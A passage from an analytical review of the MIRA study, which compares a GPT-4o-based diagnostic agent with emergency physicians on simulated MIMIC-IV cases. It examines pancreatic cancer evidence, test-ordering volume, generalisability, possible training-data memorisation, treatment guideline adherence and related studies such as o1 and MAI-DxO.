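In the top four conditions, a scan or an earlier document usually gives the diagnosis, and the patient's behaviour made almost no difference to MIRA's accuracy. This fits the idea that MIRA is most accurate when a written report is decisive. Pancreatitis fits less well, because a patient's denial doesn't change their lipase level, yet MIRA's correct diagnoses fell from ten out of ten to an average of 8.5. With only ten patients per condition, one or two unusual cases could account for that drop. No physicians took part in this experiment, so it can't explain the lead.

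### Pancreatic cancer and the earlier findings

For the 23 pancreatic cancer cases, unlike those of the other seven conditions, part of the evidence came from outside the hospital's own tests. The team prepared summaries of earlier findings for these cases, which MIRA could retrieve with an additional tool.

Kather told a referee that the patient interview could not always supply this information, because hospitals sometimes send each other results that the patient never hears about. This is a good reason, and a real emergency doctor would read reports from other hospitals too. But for pneumonia, the team handled a similar gap by excluding patients whose outside chest X-ray was missing from the database. Kather attributes the exception for pancreatic cancer to the way doctors refer these patients and document their cases.

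The supplement by Kather includes the form used to extract the summaries from the discharge letters. One field records whether the patient had a "secured" diagnosis of pancreatic cancer before the current admission. Another records the results of outside scans, word for word, and a third records all earlier findings, including biopsies. A fourth records the reason for admission. One example given for it is a planned Whipple operation, which removes the head of the pancreas and part of the small intestine, and patients who arrive for that operation usually know about the tumour.

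The form also covers events during the current stay, including whether the patient had a Whipple operation and what a biopsy found. MIRA should not have had access to these details. Kather describes the summaries as containing information from before the admission, so the team presumably used those fields for something else, but the supplement doesn't specify which fields the tool returned.

"Diagnosis" can therefore mean different things within these 23 cases. If a biopsy has already confirmed the cancer, MIRA only has to find that result and repeat it. If an outside scan has shown a mass, cancer is the likely explanation, though a careful doctor might write "suspected" until a tissue result arrives. Only a patient with no earlier tests, who has symptoms such as jaundice and weight loss, needs a new diagnosis in the usual sense.

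Kather doesn't report how many patients were in each situation, but most had probably already had some tests. When the team tried to trick the patient agent into revealing the diagnosis, the agent mentioned earlier tests in nine of the ten pancreatic cancer cases. The selection rules also suggest earlier testing, because the team kept only patients whose emergency department diagnosis already fitted the condition. A department can rarely diagnose a new pancreatic cancer on the first day without a scan or an earlier report.

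In the pancreatic cancer cases only, MIRA's instructions also reminded it to check for information from previous visits or outside sources after taking the history. According to Kather, the physicians had the same access, but the supplement contains no equivalent reminder for them. However, if the tool for retrieving this information appeared in the physicians' menu only for pancreatic cancer, a doctor who saw about five of these patients could have noticed the connection and used it as a clue, while MIRA could not.

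MIRA and the physicians each diagnosed 18 of the 21 cases correctly, which is not impressive given this much help. Each missed three cases that the other got right. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been clinically reasonable. For example, a patient with known cancer may come to the emergency department because the tumour has blocked the bile duct and caused cholangitis, an infection of the bile ducts. A doctor who wrote "cholangitis" would have identified the urgent problem but received no credit.

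Borderline answers about pancreatic cancer could also explain why MIRA scored 273 in one comparison and apparently 271 in the other. Its totals for the other seven conditions are identical in both, so if both overall scores are right, it had 18 correct answers on pancreatic cancer in one comparison and 16 in the other. An answer such as "pancreatic mass, probably malignant" might have been marked correct in one comparison and incorrect in the other.

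These cases are weak evidence that MIRA can detect a new pancreatic cancer, but they do not account for its lead over the specialists. Without them, MIRA would have diagnosed 255 of 290 cases correctly (87.9%) and the specialists 225 (77.6%), a lead of 10.3 percentage points.

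## Whether MIRA did better because it ordered more tests

A doctor can miss a diagnosis by not ordering the test that would reveal it or by misreading the result. Both errors lower diagnostic accuracy in the same way, so MIRA's lead could come from gathering more information, reasoning better about it, or both. MIRA obtained many more blood results than the physicians but ordered fewer scans.

### More blood values, fewer scans

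MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood values that the hospital had recorded in the first 24 hours. The two physician groups requested 28.3% and 34.6%, according to Kather's replies. The first version of the article gave 34.6% for the original six physicians, a group of mixed seniority, so 28.3% must be the figure for the board-certified group. With about 36 recorded values per case, MIRA saw roughly 18, the board-certified group 10 and the mixed-seniority group 12.

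The supplement by Kather also compares MIRA with the board-certified physician case by case. It looks at recorded tests that each failed to order, and at extra tests that each ordered although the hospital had no result for them:

| | MIRA had fewer | Physician had fewer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded blood values missed | 275 | 29 | 7 |
| Extra blood values | 106 | 186 | 19 |
| Recorded imaging missed | 22 | 45 | 244 |
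| Extra imaging | 130 | 22 | 159 |
| Recorded microbiology missed | 26 | 35 | 250 |
| Extra microbiology | 48 | 20 | 243 |

MIRA missed fewer of the blood values on record than the specialists did, and requested slightly more that were not on record. Its median rate of these extra values was 13%, against 9% for the specialists. If these are percentages of the number of values on record, which best fits the imaging figures, MIRA requested four or five extra values per case and the specialists about three. The totals would then be roughly 23 blood values per case for MIRA and 13 for the specialists.

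The pattern for imaging is the reverse. In a separate count in the supplement, the specialists more often matched the recorded imaging, by 46 cases to 22 (p = 0.005). They also requested more scans that the hospital had never done, typically one for every scan on record, while MIRA typically requested none. The simulation may have encouraged this, because a physician who asked for an ultrasound and got no result might then have asked for a CT. The ultrasound would count as an extra scan, and the CT might count as a match.

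The specialists also matched the recorded microbiology more often, by 47 cases to 26 in the separate count (p = 0.019). This difference is less certain, because it shrinks to 35 against 26 in the comparison above and is no longer significant. Kather doesn't explain why the two counts differ. The specialists' advantage also came mostly from conditions that a culture doesn't diagnose. They led 26 to 2 in diverticulitis, pulmonary embolism, cholecystitis and pancreatitis. In pneumonia and urinary tract infection, where cultures matter more, MIRA led 20 to 19.

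The gap was clearer for the physical examination. MIRA requested it in 36 cases in which the board-certified physician did not, and the reverse happened in 7. Against the mixed-seniority group, the split was 35 to 8. This would not count as over-testing, since an examination costs little and emergency physicians routinely do one. In the simulation, however, a physician who forgot to select it did not receive findings such as tenderness in the lower right abdomen.

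Kather doesn't report how many of those 36 cases were among the 48 that only MIRA diagnosed correctly. If many were, part of MIRA's lead came from the physicians skipping a step they would rarely skip with a patient in front of them.

### A single score for missed and extra tests

Counting only the recorded tests that someone requested would reward ordering everything on the menu. The team therefore also used a Tversky distance, named after the psychologist Amos Tversky, which penalises missed and extra tests separately. Its general form is:

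distance = 1 − both / (both + *a* × extra + *b* × missed)

Here "both" is the number of tests that appear in both the order and the record, and *a* and *b* set the penalties. A distance of 0 means the order and the record are identical, and 1 means they share no tests.

In the supplement, Kather doesn't give the weights for diagnostic tests. For the separate analysis of procedures, the team made an extra item count twice as much as a missed one. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) applies the same two-to-one weighting to test orders. With those weights, three doctors facing a record of ten tests would score as follows:

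| | On the record and ordered | Extra | Missed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 − 5/12 = 0.58 |
| Doctor B | 3 | 0 | 7 | 1 − 3/10 = 0.70 |
| Doctor C | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 − 10/30 = 0.67 |

Doctor C ordered twice as many tests as the hospital and scored worse than Doctor A, as intended. The same thing happens with real systems. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* compares four of them on 546 cases. The system that requested the largest share of the recorded blood tests (49.7%) still had the largest average distance (0.713), while another that requested 43.9% had the smallest (0.580).

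But Doctor B, who ordered only three tests, has the worst score. If those tests were enough for the right diagnosis, B was the most efficient. The Tversky distance can't show that efficiency, because it measures only how closely someone's orders resemble the hospital's.

Kather reports that MIRA's imaging orders were closer to the record than the physicians' by this measure, although the physicians ordered slightly more of the recorded scans. Ordering few extra scans raised MIRA's score more than missing some recorded ones lowered it.

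### Why the hospital's orders are a doubtful standard

Kather accepts that the hospital's orders are only one of many valid routes to a diagnosis. Some blood values are on record only because they belong to a standard panel. The choice between ultrasound and CT can depend on which machine is free and who is available to operate it. The original doctors may also have acted on something they saw or heard at the bedside but never wrote down.

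A record of the first 24 hours can also include tests that doctors ordered after the diagnosis, to prepare for an operation or check the effect of treatment. An emergency physician who stops at the diagnosis will be counted as missing all of these.

Only tests on the record returned a result, so the match with the record is more useful as a measure of how much information each side received. It does not show whether MIRA's roughly 18 blood results per case, or the specialists' 10, were an appropriate number.

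### The over-testing objection and the reply

The first version of the article presented the test-ordering results as evidence of efficiency, and said that MIRA mirrored clinical practice "while minimizing unnecessary diagnostics". A referee thought that MIRA might simply have a lower threshold for testing, and asked the team to tone this claim down or support it with more experiments.

In the second round, the same referee objected more sharply, writing that an agent that becomes more accurate just by ordering more tests is "not necessarily intelligent — it is just expensive". In a real health system, this would raise costs and turn up incidental findings, which can lead to further investigations that harm the patient. The referee had expected experiments to analyse, explain and improve the agent's test ordering.

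Kather replied with four arguments. The gap was small in absolute terms, as MIRA typically requested seven more of the recorded blood values per case than the specialists did. MIRA still requested only about half of what the hospital had measured. The extra requests were for cheap blood tests, not scans, which cost more and can expose patients to radiation. Some of the extra values, such as kidney function and electrolytes, also help doctors prescribe safely.

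The team also proposed adding a second agent that would track spending and veto low-value orders, an idea borrowed from Microsoft's MAI-DxO. The referee accepted the reply, reasoning that the over-ordering was limited to low-harm blood tests.

### How well the reply holds up

The argument about cost is mostly sound. Blood values come in groups, and in the worked pneumonia case the first nine values MIRA requested all belong to one blood count. A physician who ticked only haemoglobin, white cells and platelets would have missed six of the nine, but a real hospital laboratory would have reported all nine from the same sample at little or no extra cost. The typical gap of seven values could therefore amount to less than one panel.

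For the same reason, the gap between 51% and 28% overstates how much more diagnostic information MIRA had. Several values in a blood count, such as the average amount of haemoglobin per red cell, rarely affect an emergency diagnosis, so the physicians had little reason to tick a separate box for each.

The comparison with the hospital is less convincing. The "about half" figure excludes MIRA's extra requests, and including them brings the total closer to two thirds of the hospital's number. The comparison is also between one visit to a simulated emergency department and a full day of hospital care.

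Cheap tests can also add costs by leading to follow-up tests. Laboratories usually set a normal range so that about 95% of healthy people fall inside it. With seven additional values, a healthy person would have about a 30% chance of at least one abnormal result if the values were independent (1 − 0.95⁷). Values from the same panel tend to move together, so the true figure is lower, but some patients would still have unnecessary follow-up tests. The simulation could not count these because each case ended at admission.

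The imaging data support the reply well. MIRA requested fewer extra scans than the specialists in 130 cases and more in only 22, and Kather reports that it never ordered two CTs of the same region for any of the 574 patients. But the counts don't separate CT from ultrasound or X-ray, and MIRA's planning instructions favour the most accurate scan, so fewer scans may not mean less radiation.

The referee had also asked, in effect, whether the tests explained MIRA's higher accuracy. Their low price doesn't answer that question, because a cheap test can still decide a diagnosis, as a lipase blood test can in a case of pancreatitis.

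### Did the extra blood values produce the lead?

The results for the two groups of physicians suggest that the number of blood values requested was not decisive. The mixed-seniority group requested more of the recorded values than the specialists (34.6% against 28.3%) but made fewer correct diagnoses (71–72% against 78%). Differences in experience could hide a benefit from testing, but more blood results didn't make up for less training.

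The eight conditions don't show a link either. MIRA requested more of the recorded blood values than the specialists in every condition, but by very different margins:

| Condition | Cases in which MIRA matched more blood values | Cases in which the physician did | MIRA's diagnostic lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatitis | 38 | 1 | 7 cases |
| Diverticulitis | 40 | 4 | 3 cases |
| Pancreatic cancer | 18 | 2 | None |
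| Pneumonia | 22 | 3 | 5 cases |
| Appendicitis | 35 | 7 | 5 cases |
| Pulmonary embolism | 36 | 8 | 1 case |
| Cholecystitis | 33 | 6 | 2 cases |
| Urinary tract infection | 29 | 14 | 7 cases |

MIRA's margin over physicians in blood values ordered was narrowest in urinary tract infection, where it had one of its two largest diagnostic leads. In pancreatic cancer, MIRA ordered far more blood values but had no diagnostic lead. The correlation between the two margins, adjusted for the number of cases in each condition, is about −0.07, or practically zero. Eight conditions are too few to rule out a link, but a strong one would probably have produced a noticeable correlation.

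The main weakness of these counts is that they treat every blood value as equally useful. In pancreatitis, MIRA's lead could be due entirely to lipase, but the supplement doesn't report how often MIRA or the specialists requested it. Imaging probably doesn't explain that lead, since the specialists matched more of the recorded scans than MIRA did in ten pancreatitis cases and MIRA never matched more than they did.

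There is also some evidence that gathering information mattered a great deal. The physician who reviewed 90 of the cases with all the initial information on screen agreed with the hospital's diagnosis every time. Unless that physician already knew the recorded diagnoses, the specialists probably made most of their 68 errors because they never obtained the information they needed, and only a few because they misread what they had.

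This evidence suggests that MIRA did better partly because it had better information, but that which information it gathered mattered more than how many blood values it had. The physical examination, a well-chosen question to the patient and one decisive test could each be more useful than another dozen routine results. This remains an inference, because neither the supplement nor the peer review file reports a run in which MIRA and the physicians reasoned from the same results.

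### How to separate the two skills

The most direct experiment would give both sides the same fixed set of results and ask only for a diagnosis. Handing over the whole record would probably make the task too easy, as the 90 correct answers suggest, and both sides might score close to 100%. A better version would swap the files that each side had already gathered:

| | MIRA makes the diagnosis | Physicians make the diagnosis |
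|---|---|---|
| From what MIRA gathered | 87.8% | Unknown |
| From what the specialists gathered | Unknown | 78.1% |

If MIRA still scored about 88% when working from the specialists' files, its lead would come from reasoning, whereas a score of about 78% would point to how it gathered information. The team could fill in this cell without recruiting anyone, because it kept the conversations and later audited them. It would first have to remove each physician's diagnosis and any remark that revealed what the physician suspected. The other empty cell would need new physicians who had not seen the cases.

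Other researchers already score the two skills separately. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) reports one figure for recommending examinations and another for the final diagnosis, also on MIMIC-IV. GPT-4o, the model behind MIRA, had a hit ratio of 20.2% for examinations and an accuracy of 72.1% for diagnoses. Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, did slightly worse on examinations (19.2%) and slightly better on diagnoses (74.8%). The differences between the two models are within the margin of error, and the task was too different from MIRA's to compare the percentages directly.

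A test budget, such as three blood panels and one scan per case for both MIRA and each physician, would also address the referee's objection. The budget would have to count panels, because a limit on single values would again depend on how people fill in the form. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an agent that can order at most five panels, such as a blood count and a liver panel. The researchers also ran the agent with no laboratory results, which gives a baseline for measuring how much the tests add.

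Giving MIRA and the physicians the same testing budget would remove the advantage of ordering more tests, but the comparison would still combine skill at choosing tests with skill at interpreting them. MIRA could do better because it ordered a lipase test while the physician used the budget on something else. Choosing tests well is a real clinical skill, and it wouldn't require more spending.

The team could first rerun MIRA alone with instructions to order as few tests as possible, and measure how far its accuracy falls. Its current planning instructions are to request "all" the laboratory values that the symptoms or hospital routine call for, with the caveat that not every value is necessary once a decision is possible. If its accuracy stayed close to 88% with ten blood results per case, about as many as the specialists had, it would be hard to argue that this accuracy depended on extra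 blood tests.

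## Whether the result would carry over to other patients and to live care

MIRA scored 87.8% on patients whom one US hospital had admitted with one of eight conditions. Ordinary emergency patients differ from these in several ways, most of which would probably lower MIRA's score. The same differences would often lower a physician's score too, so MIRA's lead of about 10 points might hold even if its accuracy fell.

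### One US teaching hospital

One referee, a surgeon, objected that all the patients came from a tertiary academic centre, a large teaching hospital that takes difficult cases from elsewhere. Some had undergone the Whipple operation for pancreatic cancer, which very few US hospitals perform as often as this one does. Kather replied that few of the cases were pancreatic cancer and that the other conditions are common.

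This answers the point about the diseases but not the one about the hospital. MIRA could be more or less accurate at a different hospital. Patients at a referral centre tend to have more illnesses at once, so cases at a community hospital might be easier. But a big teaching hospital usually has scanners and specialist radiologists available at all hours, and MIRA works entirely from what the hospital's staff write down. With fewer scans or vaguer reports, MIRA would probably be less accurate.

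When the simulated patient spoke French or German, the test results were still in English, so those runs are a poor guide to how MIRA would perform in a hospital that writes its reports in German. The records also end in 2019, so none of the pneumonia patients had COVID-19.

A referee suggested running MIRA on several thousand more cases, including some from outside MIMIC-IV, since the LLM judge could mark them without taking up physicians' time. Kather declined because 574 cases was already more than in comparable studies, and said others could use the released code to test MIRA on more varied data. The bigger weakness, though, is that the cases came from a single hospital. A few hundred patients from a different hospital would be much more informative than another thousand from the same one, which would narrow the margin of error around 88.9%.

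### What eight conditions leave out

Most people who come to an emergency department with abdominal pain have none of the eight conditions. The figures that Kather gives from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for 2022 are enough for a rough estimate:

| | US emergency visits |
|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, from any cause | about 13 million |
| Urinary tract infection | about 1.66 million |
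| Gallstone disease | about 500,000 |
| Diverticular disease | about 336,000 |
| Pancreatic disease | about 315,000 |

Kather gives no figure for appendicitis, but if it accounted for 500,000 visits, which is probably generous, it and the four diseases would add up to about 3.3 million. Even if all these patients had abdominal pain, which is far from true of urinary tract infection, they would make up only about a quarter of the 13 million. The rest have other conditions, such as a kidney stone, constipation or a stomach bug, or pain that nobody can explain that day.

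If 250 of 1,000 patients with abdominal pain had one of the eight conditions, MIRA would diagnose about 222 of them correctly at 88.9% accuracy. Its overall accuracy would depend mostly on the other 750, about whom the study provides no evidence. Overall accuracy would be 67% if MIRA diagnosed 60% of those 750 correctly, and 90% if it diagnosed 90% of them correctly.

False alarms would matter too. If MIRA wrongly diagnosed one of the eight conditions in 10% of the 750, there would be 75 false alarms alongside the 222 correct diagnoses, so about one in four of these diagnoses would be wrong. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, about one in sixteen would be wrong. Some of the misdiagnosed patients might have unnecessary antibiotics or even surgery.

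MIRA did not have a list of the eight conditions, so its method isn't restricted to them. But a wider range of diseases would probably lower both its score and the physicians'. MIRA's lead over the physicians could shrink if experienced doctors are particularly good at recognising patients with nothing serious, a skill the test did not require.

### Clear cases and patients who had to stay

Removing cases without a supportable first-day diagnosis probably raised the scores of both MIRA and the physicians. In live care, MIRA would have the advantage of a real laboratory that would run most of the tests it requested, including the two that were missing in the pneumonia case. But it would have to wait much longer for bacterial cultures than in the simulation.

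The surgeon also pointed out that the hospital had admitted every patient in the set, which could have raised or lowered MIRA's accuracy, depending on the disease. Someone with early appendicitis would be harder to diagnose than someone ill enough to be admitted, because their pain may be milder and their blood results less abnormal. But an otherwise healthy young woman with a urinary tract infection often describes typical symptoms, while an older patient admitted with the same infection may be confused and have several other illnesses. Including milder cases could therefore raise MIRA's score on urinary tract infection, its second-weakest condition.

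### The test with patients who could go home

MIMIC-IV lacks the histories and examination findings of patients who went home directly from the emergency department. To test MIRA on such patients, the team made four versions of each of 20 templates from the database, giving 80 cases, 40 of pneumonia and 40 of pulmonary embolism. Clinicians wrote or adjusted the histories, vital signs and test results, and set either admission or discharge as the correct decision for each version.

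The team chose these two diseases because doctors already have scores for deciding who can safely go home. CURB-65, the score for pneumonia, counts confusion, raised urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. The equivalent for pulmonary embolism is sPESI. MIRA had to make the diagnosis and then choose between admission and discharge. Kather gives these results in the supplement:

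| | Needed admission | Of these, MIRA admitted | Could go home | Of these, MIRA admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 20 | 20 | 20 | 6 |
| Pneumonia | 18 | 18 | 22 | 3 |
| Total | 38 | 38 | 42 | 9 |

MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed a bed, and all nine of its errors were unneeded admissions. This is the safer kind of error, since sending home a patient with a dangerous clot in the lung is usually worse than keeping a healthy one overnight. But a system that admitted everyone would also have missed none of the 38, so MIRA's record on the 42 patients who didn't need a bed is more informative. It correctly sent home 33 of them (79%). In replying to the referees, Kather emphasised the perfect record on needed admissions and did not mention the nine unneeded ones.

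No misses in 38 cases is statistically compatible with a miss rate of up to about 9%. The uncertainty is larger than this because the cases are versions of only 20 templates. If the 38 cases are only as informative as 20 separate patients would be, the upper limit is about 17%.

Kather told the referees that MIRA justified its decisions without explicit instructions to use CURB-65 or sPESI. But the tool for closing a case came with an instruction to include clinical scores whenever possible, and it gave a different score as the example. MIRA therefore had a strong hint that a score would be useful, though it still had to choose a suitable one and apply it correctly.

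No physicians took this test, so it can't show whether nine unneeded admissions is a good or bad result. The supplement's tables on the test cover only the decision to admit, so they don't show whether MIRA's diagnostic accuracy differs in milder illness.

### Had GPT-4o already seen the records?

OpenAI doesn't disclose what text it used to train GPT-4o. In the third round of review, a referee noted that this text could plausibly have included MIMIC-IV and asked the team to acknowledge this. If it did, MIRA's score might partly reflect memorized cases, and its accuracy on new patients would be lower.

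Kather agreed to add a note but thought the overlap unlikely, because researchers must register, complete training and sign an agreement before using the database. According to the note, the results could be "cautiously interpreted as a possible upper bound" on performance.

The access rules make it unlikely that OpenAI collected the whole database from the open web. Parts of it could still have reached the training data if, for example, a researcher had put extracts in a public code repository. GPT-4o might then have recalled the diagnosis from a distinctive set of blood results or a phrase in a scan report. MIRA never received the discharge letter and got the history only in the patient agent's words, which would make such recall harder.

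The other limits affect both MIRA and the physicians, but only MIRA could have benefited from having seen the records before. Memory of those records would have to account for 30 of its 273 correct answers, or 11%, to explain its whole lead over the specialists.

There is weak evidence that MIRA did not rely heavily on memorised records. It did worst on pneumonia and urinary tract infection, which the physicians also found hard, but memorised records would have helped with these as much as with appendicitis. MIRA could still have remembered a few dozen cases.

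A better test would use records that GPT-4o cannot have seen, such as those of patients treated after its training ended. New physicians would have to diagnose the same cases, because a lower score for MIRA alone could simply mean that the new cases were harder. With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

| | MIRA | Physicians | MIRA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published test, rounded | 88% | 78% | 10 points |
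| New records, if the cases are harder | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| New records, if MIRA had an unfair advantage | 80% | 78% | 2 points |

The new records should ideally come from the same hospital, because at a different one MIRA's lead could also shrink due to difficulty with unfamiliar reports. About 250 new cases would usually be enough to detect an eight-point fall in MIRA's own accuracy, but the comparison with physicians would need more.

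A quicker check would be to give GPT-4o the first half of a MIMIC-IV record and see whether it continues the text word for word. If it did so repeatedly, that would be strong evidence that it had memorised records, but failure would not prove that it had never seen them.

### Treatment after the diagnosis

Because a correct diagnosis helps a patient only if the right treatment follows, the team also compared treatment orders with current guidelines, apparently in patients whom both MIRA and the physician had diagnosed correctly. Across 210 patients, MIRA's orders met an average of 81% of the recommendations per patient, compared with 46% for the board-certified physicians. In the comparison with the mixed-seniority group, MIRA averaged 80% and the physicians 44%.

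An LLM judge decided whether each order met the guideline, and a physician who reviewed 256 of these decisions agreed with 242 (95%). The following counts, added up from the supplement by Kather, separate the kinds of treatment:

| Treatment | Checks | MIRA met the guideline | Board-certified group met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain relief | 187 | 161 (86%) | 62 (33%) |
| Antibiotics | 172 | 136 (79%) | 106 (62%) |
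| Intravenous fluids | 66 | 49 (74%) | 31 (47%) |
| Blood thinners | 38 | 37 (97%) | 33 (87%) |
| Nutrition | 32 | 20 (63%) | 14 (44%) |
| Total | 495 | 403 (81%) | 246 (50%) |

MIRA passed 157 more checks than the physicians, and pain relief accounts for 99 of them (63%). The gap was much smaller for blood thinners, the main treatment for pulmonary embolism, and was not statistically significant. In cholecystitis, the physicians met the antibiotic guideline slightly more often than MIRA, in 28 of 34 patients compared with 24.

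Kather's point that emergency physicians often leave some orders to the ward also applies to supportive treatment, such as correcting moderately abnormal salt levels, which MIRA tended to order earlier than the physicians did. This practice could also explain some of the missing fluid and nutrition orders, but probably not the missing pain relief.

The team also compared the real hospital's treatment of these patients with the guidelines, and Kather told the referees that agreement was generally high for fluids and pain relief. The hospital record covers more than the emergency department, so it isn't directly comparable with the simulation. Still, it suggests that the physicians' 33% for pain relief reflects how they used the simulation more than how doctors treat patients. That MIRA's treatment orders were more complete than the physicians' is therefore poor evidence that its patients would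 receive better care.

A board-certified physician reviewed the safety of 468 of MIRA's drug orders for 56 patients. The physician found no severe drug interactions, allergy conflicts, unsafe opioid orders, doses unsuitable for the patient's kidneys, or dangerous orders for drugs that can disturb the heart rhythm.

The physician found some smaller mistakes. The route was wrong in 15 orders and the dose in 11. MIRA ordered the anti-nausea drug ondansetron twice for one patient. For another, it correctly started the blood thinners warfarin and enoxaparin together but did not specify when to stop the enoxaparin.

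One referee thought about 56 cases were too few to test an autonomous agent. With no severe problem in 56 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Kather responded by extending part of the review to all 311 shared cases, and reported no severe errors among the drugs MIRA had added for other acute problems or symptoms. Four patients with pulmonary embolism received antibiotics that the reviewer later considered unnecessary, though defensible at the time.

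The Financial Times article *AI medical tools match or surpass doctors for advice*, published on its Chinese site (FT中文网), reports that MIRA's developers acknowledged that a "small but non-zero" share of its suggested care deviated from best practice. "Small" fits the safety review better than the guideline comparison, in which MIRA failed 92 of 495 checks (19%).

### What outside experts said

Most of the outside experts treated MIRA as promising research that still needs testing on patients. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026) collected several reactions on publication. In one, Valencia (2026), director of life sciences at Barcelona's national supercomputing centre, described MIRA and Google's AMIE as significant technical advances but "research developments", not systems in use in hospitals. Valencia added that MIRA matched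 or exceeded physicians in many of the conditions, but not all.

Wei Xing told Science Media Centre Spain that the MIRA study was careful and that its use of real historical records was a strength compared with the AMIE study. That is fair, since real records include irrelevant findings and gaps that an invented case might leave out. But the history came from conversation with a simulated patient based on those records, so this strength applies more to the test results than to the history-taking.

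Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that the most disruptive thing about MIRA is its attempt to show that AI can work like a physician inside the hospital environment, rather than any improvement in diagnosis. The study supports this less strongly than "disruptive" suggests, because MIRA worked in a test copy of the hospital environment, where orders had no consequences.

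In *A New Framework for Evaluating Medical Intelligence*, the pathologist Reis-Filho praised the work and called prospective clinical validation "the next logical step". A prospective study follows patients from the time they arrive, instead of using old records. Reis-Filho added that hospital infrastructure and reliable access to the underlying models would matter as much as the models themselves.

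### Towards a trial with real patients

Pharmaphorum reports that MIRA's developers also think it is too early for real-world use. Kather told the referees that the next step was carefully designed prospective evaluations in hospitals.

A trial could begin by running MIRA in the background on current patients, while their doctors treated them as usual without seeing its answers. This would test its accuracy on an ordinary mix of patients, with little risk to them. It would also avoid the training-data problem, because GPT-4o could not have been trained on records that did not yet exist. Someone would still have to ask the patients MIRA's questions, and MIRA would receive only the results of tests their doctors had ordered.

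If physicians have to approve MIRA's decisions, as the team proposes for early use, the accuracy of the two together matters more than MIRA's own score. The 311 shared cases give a rough range. Both MIRA and the board-certified physician were right in 225 cases, and only one of them was right in another 66. If the approving physician always chose the right answer in those 66 cases, 291 diagnoses (94%) would be correct. If they always chose the wrong one, only 225 (72%) would be correct, which is below the specialists' own score. The study didn't test how well physicians can tell when MIRA is wrong.

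Kather told the referees that the team was already working on follow-up studies of how well the results generalise. In September 2026, idw's *Dresdner Forschende entwickeln lokalen KI-Agenten zur verlässlichen Unterstützung medizinischer Entscheidungen* (2026) announced that Dresden researchers had developed a "local" AI agent to support medical decisions. "Local" usually means that the software runs on an institution's own computers, which could help with the reliable access that Reis-Filho considers important. The announcement describes an agent's development and is not evidence of how MIRA performs with real patients.

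## What other studies of AI and physicians found

MIRA is one of several AI systems that have scored higher than physicians on diagnostic tests. In the best-known studies with this result, the AI systems scored between 67% and about 85%, and the physicians scored between 20% and 79%. Much of this variation probably comes from how each team chose its cases and which answers it accepted as correct.

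### Emergency records without a list of conditions

The closest comparison is a study of o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in December 2024. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested it on emergency records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, also the source of MIMIC-IV. They randomly picked 80 patients from a two-week period, all admitted to general medicine or intensive care, and could retrieve data for 79. *Science* published the final version, with 76 cases, in April 2026.

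The researchers took text directly from the record at three stages. At triage, this text was little more than the patient's complaint, the vital signs and a nurse's note. By admission, it included examination findings, blood results, scan reports and the treating doctors' own assessments. The researchers gave the same text to o1 and to two board-certified internists.

Each could list up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians, who did not know who had written which list, accepted a list if it contained the final diagnosis or something very close to it. These were the results for the 79 cases:

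| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The journal version has slightly different figures. At triage, o1 scored 67.1% (51 of 76 cases) and the physicians scored 50.0% (38) and 55.3% (42), according to the medical reference service epocrates. With more information, o1 reached 82% and the physicians 70% and 79%, according to Medical Brief's *AI beats doctors in Harvard emergency triage diagnosis trial*. This second difference was not statistically significant.

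### Why 67% may be as good as 88%

At triage, o1 had no blood results or scans, while MIRA could request both. The o1 study also used a random sample of medical admissions, whereas MIRA's cases were limited to eight conditions and to patients whose emergency and discharge diagnoses agreed.

At the admission stage, when most of the evidence was in the record, the two physicians still got only 70% and 79% of cases right. The physician who reviewed MIRA's cases with all the initial information agreed with the hospital in all 90, which suggests that those cases were much easier to diagnose.

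The scoring, however, was easier for o1, since it could name five diseases and MIRA had to settle on a final diagnosis. Allowing several answers can raise a score considerably. Brodeur and colleagues also gave o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its list included the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of them, but its first suggestion was correct in only 52%.

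The most important difference from MIRA is that o1 asked no questions and ordered no tests. It gave a second opinion on notes that nurses and doctors had written. This makes the study less like emergency medicine, but because o1 and the physicians read the same text, o1's lead at triage can't have come from ordering more tests. The MIRA study leaves that possibility open for MIRA's lead. The researchers also report that GPT-4o, MIRA's model, consistently outperformed the physicians on these cases. That is some evidence that part of MIRA's lead came from reasoning, although o1's lead shrank as more information was added to the record.

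Both physicians diagnosed every patient, whereas each of the four specialists compared with MIRA saw only about a quarter of the cases. On the same patients, the two physicians' accuracy differed by 6 to 10 percentage points. At admission, for example, o1 was 4 points ahead of one and 11 ahead of the other. With 79 cases, some of that difference could be chance, but it fits the concern that MIRA's lead might have been quite different against four other doctors.

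Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out that the study gives little information about whether the AI diagnosed some patients less well, such as older people or those who don't speak English. Like the MIRA study, it left out everything a doctor would learn by looking at the patient.

### Hard published cases, with a price on each test

Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses language models to imitate a panel of physicians who suggest diagnoses and choose tests. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, its developers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a step-by-step exercise. The AI or physician starts with a short summary and must ask a "gatekeeper" model for each further finding. Each visit and test adds to the total cost.

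Maginative's *Microsoft's MAI-DxO Crushes Doctors at Medical Diagnosis while Cutting Costs* gives the 2025 result as 85.5% accuracy for the AI and 20% for physicians. OR Manager's *Microsoft AI outperforms doctors in diagnostic accuracy, cost efficiency* (2025) reports 80% for the AI and 20% for physicians, with diagnostic costs 20% lower for the AI. The AI scores probably differ because the developers tested several versions of the system.

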